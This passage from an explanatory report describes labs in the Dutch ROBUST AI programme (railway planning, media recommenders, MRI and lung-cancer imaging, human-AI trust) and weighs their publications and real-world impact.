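- how to make plans that withstand disturbances
- how to repair a plan quickly when circumstances change
- which changes to the track would add the most capacity
- how to reuse earlier solutions, so that planners recognise the plans they get

The last of these is an unusual aim for optimisation research. The most efficient plan may look nothing like last week's, which makes it harder for planners to check. A slightly less efficient plan could be better if planners can spot its mistakes.

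Talha Özüdoğru's project is about how railway planners make decisions, how AI changes those decisions and how to explain a computer's plan to them. Utrecht University's *Understanding decision-making and human-AI collaboration by railway planners* argues that full automation is often undesirable in railway planning, because the stakes are high and experts know things about the railway that help them do the job.

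The lab is also building an open-source hub planner. The poster *Smart Tracks* (Hanou, de Heer and colleagues, 2025) presents it together with work on freight trains. Freight is harder to plan because much of it crosses borders, which brings extra disturbances. The researchers want to have a first prototype that planners can interact with by the end of the project.

### TAIM: diversity in what people watch

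TAIM studies recommender systems, the software that suggests what to watch or read next. The University of Amsterdam and Maastricht University work on it with the broadcaster RTL. Maarten de Rijke and Nava Tintarev are the scientific directors.

Five PhD students are to develop ways to measure and improve diversity and inclusion in media, according to Maastricht University's *Artificial Intelligence programme ROBUST receives additional €25 million in funding from NWO*. Measuring diversity is a research problem in itself because a lack of it can arise at different points.

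If women present 40% of the programmes on a broadcaster's streaming service but only 20% of the ones it recommends, the recommender has halved their share, and its designers should change it. If women present only 20% of the programmes to begin with, the same recommendations reflect the catalogue, and the broadcaster would have to change what it makes or buys. Someone who saw only the recommendations could not tell these cases apart.

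Sally Wyatt and Annika Richterich supervise a project on bias in media recommenders at Maastricht's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The PhD candidate works closely with RTL, according to Maastricht University's *Sally Wyatt and Annika Richterich receive PhD funding within AI program ROBUST*. This could let the candidate see how the company makes its choices, which an outsider testing the website could not. It also means RTL is helping to pay for research that could lead to criticism of its own service.

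### ILUSTRE: sustainability in Curaçao

ILUSTRE is the ROBUST lab furthest from the Dutch universities that run the programme. It focuses on AI and data science for sustainability in Curaçao, a Caribbean island that is a separate country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. JADS announced the lab with LaNubia as the outside partner but did not describe the lab's research questions or PhD projects.

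ILUSTRE's location in Curaçao could make it a useful test for the rest of the programme. The island differs from the European Netherlands in climate, economy and population size, so models trained on European data could easily fail there. A small island also produces less data for training new models. It is unclear whether the lab studies these problems.

### AI clinics for smaller firms

Most small companies can't afford to co-fund a standard ICAI lab, but they can take part through the AI clinics. A firm brings a problem that AI might help with and works on it with a team of students. The firm gains some expertise, and the students get practical experience.

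Erasmus University Rotterdam described the Zuid-Holland clinic as one of six spread across the regional hubs of the Netherlands AI Coalition. TU Delft's clinic funding is for the same province. Neither university gave a budget, a starting date or a target for the number of firms.

Both announcements describe plans, so it is unclear how many clinics have since taken place or how many firms they have helped. A better measure of success than the number of firms helped would be how many still use what the students built a year later. A student team can find out fairly cheaply whether AI suits a problem, but a small firm needs someone to maintain the system after the students leave.

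## What the labs have published and what it shows

ICAI's *ROBUST Publications 2024*, published in November 2024, is the best starting point for counting the programme's research. It has 56 entries from 12 labs, but four papers appear twice, leaving 52 distinct entries.

| Lab | Entries | Different papers |
|---|---|---|
| GENIUS | 18 | 16 |
| FAIR | 11 | 9 |
| FEP | 6 | 6 |
| TAIM | 4 | 4 |
| TAIMRI, MERAI, AI for Parkinson, CARA | 3 each | 3 each |
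| SAFEGUARD | 2 | 2 |
| RAIL, Healthy AI, AI4MRI | 1 each | 1 each |
| Total | 56 | 52 |

None of the 17 labs is called FAIR, but the FAIR papers are all about car radar, so it is probably EAISI Mobility, the lab with the chip company NXP. The list has nothing from STROKE, AI for Energy Grids, ASMPT, REM or ILUSTRE.

GENIUS has by far the most papers, although it only launched at the start of 2024. Ujwal Gadiraju or Jie Yang of TU Delft co-wrote all 16, and some of the work is older than the lab. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of research on robust AI by Tocchetti, Corti, Balayn and colleagues, went online more than a year before the launch. ICAI's total therefore seems to cover what the labs' members published, which may include work that ROBUST didn't fund.

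TAIMRI is a clearer case. In January 2024, BIGR gave the first names of the lab's five PhD students. All five names appear in the author lists on ICAI's page for the lab, four of them as first authors.

ICAI's pages for individual labs include more recent work. The pages for TAIMRI, AI4MRI, MERAI, RAIL and GENIUS together have 30 entries dated 2025 or 2026, 24 of them from the two MRI labs. The only recent entry for GENIUS is *A.I. Robustness* again, because a journal published it in 2025.

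These pages are also incomplete. TAIMRI's page leaves out two of the lab's three papers from the 2024 list. ICAI's *TAIM Lab* page seems to list no publications, although Maastricht University's *Trustworthy AI in Media Lab* announced two accepted papers in May 2025. Together, these sources list 84 different items, but the real total is probably higher.

The items vary a lot in academic weight. AI4MRI's 13 entries include five journal articles, five contributions to the annual meeting of the main MRI society and three workshop papers. TAIMRI's include a bachelor's thesis, the only item labelled as a thesis on the five lab pages. The lack of labelled PhD theses isn't surprising, since most of the PhD students started in 2023 or 2024.

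The total number of PhD candidates hired does not appear to be public. ICAI reported in July 2026 that RAIL had five working full-time, so RAIL and TAIMRI together account for 10 of the 85 positions planned for the first cohort. Totals for software and patents are also hard to find, although two of the FEP papers present software packages, GraphPPL.jl and RxEnvironments.jl.

A paper's acknowledgements are better evidence that it belongs to ROBUST than its appearance on one of ICAI's lists. Leiden University gives the grant number as KICH3.LTP.20.006, along with a standard sentence naming the funders. Counting the papers that include this number would give a more reliable total than the lists do.

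### Measuring brain tissue with a diffusion model

One of the early TAIMRI papers is *qMRIDiffuser* (2024), by Shishuai Wang and colleagues. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to measure a property of brain tissue called T1.

An ordinary MRI scan shows which spots are brighter than others, but the brightness has no unit and depends on the scanner and its settings. Quantitative MRI instead measures a physical value at each spot, such as T1, the time tissue takes to recover its magnetisation after the scanner disturbs it. T1 differs between types of tissue.

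In a simple version of the measurement, the signal at time t is S(t) = S0 × (1 − e^(−t/T1)), where S0 is the full strength of the signal. A single image can't separate S0 from T1, so the scanner takes several at different times. If T1 is 900 milliseconds, the signal reaches 63% of S0 after 900 milliseconds and 86% after 1,800, so the second image is 1.37 times as bright as the first. If T1 is 1,400 milliseconds, the ratio at the same two times is 1.53. The standard approach fits this curve separately at every point in the brain, which takes many images and is sensitive to noise.

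A diffusion model learns to make the whole map at once. In training, the computer takes a known T1 map and mixes it with random noise:

noisy map = √a × true map + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of *a* drops from 1 to 0 over many steps, until only noise remains. At each step the network takes the noisy map and the scan images as input and learns to predict the noise. To map a new patient, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the patient's scan.

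Because the starting noise is random, each run gives a slightly different map, and the spread between runs is a measure of uncertainty. If ten runs all give about 900 milliseconds at one point on the map, that value deserves more confidence than if they range from 700 to 1,200. But the runs can also agree and be wrong, for example about a rare lesion that was missing from the training data. Another hospital would have to use the same starting noise to reproduce a map exactly.

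Judging by the titles on ICAI's page, the lab's later work addresses some of these weaknesses. A 2026 paper adds "data consistency", which generally means checking the generated map against the measurements. In the example above, a T1 of 900 milliseconds implies a ratio of 1.37 between the two images. If the scanner measured 1.53, the map is wrong at that point, even if it looks plausible. This check gets weaker as scans get faster, because many maps can fit a small amount of data.

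Two other works use "partial diffusion", which usually means starting from a rough estimate instead of pure noise to reduce the number of steps. One of them, the bachelor's thesis, works towards a one-minute brain scan.

Wang and colleagues also explored whether ordinary colour photographs, which are plentiful, could replace scarce quantitative brain maps as training data. Using photographs might be safer too, because a model not trained on healthy brains would be less likely to show healthy tissue where there is a tumour.

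This research is mainly about accuracy. To know whether the maps help patients, the lab would also have to test whether doctors make better decisions with them.

### Unfamiliar data and unequal errors

Most of the other technical papers also describe experiments on existing data. MERAI's papers come closest to testing resilience. In 2025, Obreja and colleagues studied how training data affects a lung cancer model's ability to generalise to patients and scanners that weren't in its training data. In 2024, the same group had studied how much data such a model needs to match radiologists. Researchers usually study this by training one model on larger and larger amounts of data and testing each version on scans from elsewhere. If performance levels off, more of the same data won't help, and the developers need scans from different hospitals.

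MERAI also tested Sybil, an existing model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer, on outside data. The aim was to find people whose risk was low enough for screening only every two years. Someone the model wrongly places in the low-risk group would wait longer for a scan that could find the cancer.

The plan to let AI clear normal scans by itself depends on out-of-distribution detection. ICAI names this among MERAI's aims, but none of the six publications on the lab's page has it in the title.

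A larger study from the same Nijmegen group compared AI systems from an international competition with 65 radiologists at judging small lung nodules. Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026) reports that the best system did better than 62 of them. It found 12% more cancers than the average radiologist and raised 20% fewer false alarms. The scans came from European screening trials and were independent of the training data.

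This study does not count as a ROBUST result, because it is not on the lab's list and a German start-up built the winning system. Several of its authors did also write MERAI papers. The researchers still want prospective studies, which follow new patients, before anyone uses such systems in routine care. The systems in MERAI's smaller studies presumably need prospective testing too.

In 2024 Beljaards and colleagues at AI4MRI published a method that estimates how badly a patient's movement has damaged a scan, so that the software can choose a suitable reconstruction model. The lab's newer papers, listed by ICAI, include several on scanners with a magnetic field of 0.6 tesla, much weaker than the usual 1.5 or 3. One compares how software divides the brain into grey and white matter at 0.6 and 1.5 tesla. This is a direct test of distribution shift, because the software does the same task on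 brain scans from different machines.

*FedTrans* (2024), from GENIUS, is about making federated learning resilient to unreliable data sources. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. One participant with bad data can spoil the model for everyone, and nobody else can inspect that data, so the method estimates how useful each participant's contribution is.

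For parity, the most relevant recent paper is TAIM's *kNN for Whisper* (2025), by Maya Nachesa and a co-author or co-authors at the lab. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognition model, and subtitling is one of the uses that matter to RTL. In the usual version of the kNN (nearest neighbour) technique, the software stores examples of speech with the correct words. When it hears something new, it looks up the most similar examples and combines their answer with the model's own:

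final probability = λ × probability from the examples + (1 − λ) × probability from the model

The weight λ sets how much the examples count. Developers can adapt the system to new speakers by adding examples, without retraining the model.

The paper also covers the technique's effect on bias, which average accuracy would not reveal. Suppose Whisper gets 10% of words wrong for one group of speakers and 14% for another, and the technique lowers these rates to 8% and 13%. Both groups get better subtitles, but the gap between their error rates grows from 4 to 5 percentage points. ROBUST's definition of reliability doesn't determine whether this counts as progress, so the programme would have to decide.

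Experiments on existing data are useful for comparing methods, because every method gets the same test. They can also expose a failure before it harms anyone. They show much less about what happens when a tired radiologist or a hurried subtitler uses the system.

### Studies with people

GENIUS has done the most work on how people use AI. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) compared how much people trust and rely on AI in diagnostic tasks, which are about what is already the case, and prognostic tasks, which are about the future. Prognostic tasks are difficult because nobody can check the answer yet. Trust is what people think of the system, while reliance is whether they follow its advice. People can follow a system they distrust because they have no better idea.

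Relying more on an AI system doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a system is right in 80 out of 100 cases. A person who always follows it will also be right 80 times, while a person who spots half of its errors and otherwise follows it will be right 90 times. An explanation that persuades the second person to accept more of the advice could bring them down to 80.

In another GENIUS paper on this problem, He and colleagues (2024) studied whether analogies help laypeople make decisions with AI. An analogy can make a technical explanation easier to grasp, but it may also make a bad recommendation sound sensible. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include cases in which the AI is wrong.

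Corti and colleagues (2024) studied explanations for lung doctors and how the doctors' needs change. If those needs keep changing, a developer can't identify them all with one round of interviews before launch.

TAIM's other paper from 2025, by Jingwei Kang and colleagues, presents RecGaze, a dataset of eye movements. Maastricht University calls it the first for "carousels", the rows of titles that viewers scroll through on streaming services. Eye tracking can show whether a viewer rejected a programme or never saw it, which clicks alone can't. This would help TAIM work out whether a recommender gives different programmes a fair chance.

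Controlled studies can show that an explanation or a layout changes what people do. It is harder to tell how long the effect lasts, or whether a volunteer behaves like a doctor who has used the same system for a year. The AI for Parkinson lab has two papers on wrist sensors that come closer to everyday conditions. One tests measurements of arm swing while patients walk in daily life.

### From research to the railway

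RAIL's work is the closest to practical use. Its 2024 paper, by Issa Hanou and colleagues, is about rerouting late trains in a busy station area. Normally a planner or a computer looks for a new route once the delay is known. The researchers instead compute the alternatives in advance, so a new plan is available instantly.

A made-up example shows how this can work. A train should leave its platform at 10:00 for a parking yard. Route A takes 6 minutes, but another train blocks it for departures between 10:04 and 10:12. Route B takes 9 minutes and is always free. The computer works out the best choice for every possible departure time:

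- up to 10:04, take route A
- from 10:04 to 10:09, take route B
- after 10:09, wait until 10:12 and take route A

If the train is ready at 10:06, the dispatcher looks up that time in the table and sends the train along route B. The table is only valid while the other trains keep to their plan, so several delays at once are harder to deal with. Hanou and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they would follow this up with ProRail to develop decision aids for dispatchers.

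ICAI made a bigger claim in July 2026, that researchers and their partners had cut the time needed to plan a complex hub from two days to ten hours and hoped to reach one hour. These numbers are hard to interpret because two days of work is about 16 hours of a planner's time, whereas the ten hours could be computing time that runs overnight. ICAI also did not report how the plans compared in quality.

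The ten-hour figure may not come from RAIL. According to Utrecht University's *NS to work with algorithms AI Labs*, an algorithm by Roel van den Broek, who did a PhD at the university, takes more than ten hours for large stations such as Amsterdam and Utrecht and a few seconds for a small station like Enkhuizen.

NS has begun to use that algorithm. Utrecht University's *National railway operator NS uses smart software for planning at shunting yards* explains that it generates hundreds of plans, picks the best, creates hundreds of variations on it and repeats. Human planners then refine the result. The software works for smaller hubs, including Enkhuizen, Leeuwarden and Vlissingen, and NS wants to extend it to all 32 of its yards. About 120 planners still do most of the work by hand, more than a month ahead. The software should let them plan only days ahead, so that a late timetable change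 no longer undoes a month of plans.

This is a ROBUST partner using AI in practice for the problem that RAIL studies, but Utrecht University credits Van den Broek's PhD and doesn't mention ROBUST. Han Hoogeveen was closely involved in that project and also works with RAIL, so RAIL appears to build on a collaboration that had already produced a working tool. ICAI's summary of a feature in NWO's *Onderzoek Magazine* quotes Hanou as saying that it isn't realistic to expect a ready-made product from researchers, and that NS understands this.

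### Has anything reached the clinic?

There is no clear public example of a ROBUST tool in routine medical use. Philips' SmartSpeed is on the market, but the work behind it started before the programme did.

ICAI's *Translating AI Research into Clinical Reality* (2026) announces IMAGINE, a new research unit at UMC Utrecht with more than 90 researchers and no end date. It doesn't mention ROBUST or any tool from a ROBUST lab. IMAGINE will handle usability studies, clinical evaluation and regulation as well as research. Its leaders chose this format because, they argue, impact takes a long time in such a regulated field. If they are right, a five-year lab with five PhD students will rarely get a product into hospitals by itself.

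ICAI's *AI for Healthcare 2025* describes a congress in Nijmegen, organised as part of ROBUST, where researchers, doctors and companies discussed validation and regulation. Such discussions may speed up adoption later, but the congress isn't evidence that they will.

ICAI counts a broad range of things as impact. The economic impact section of its impact page includes award nominations for GENIUS and the page that defines ROBUST's six dimensions, neither of which is evidence that a company or patient has benefited.

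The official indicators have a similar gap. A short conference abstract and a large trial each count as one publication, and ICAI asks the labs only for the number of patents each year. A lab gets no extra credit for testing its model at a second hospital or for finding out that a partner's product doesn't work.

In NWO's mid-term evaluation, due around 2027, the reviewers could ask for each lab which systems people outside the lab have tested, what went wrong in those tests, and who still uses the systems.
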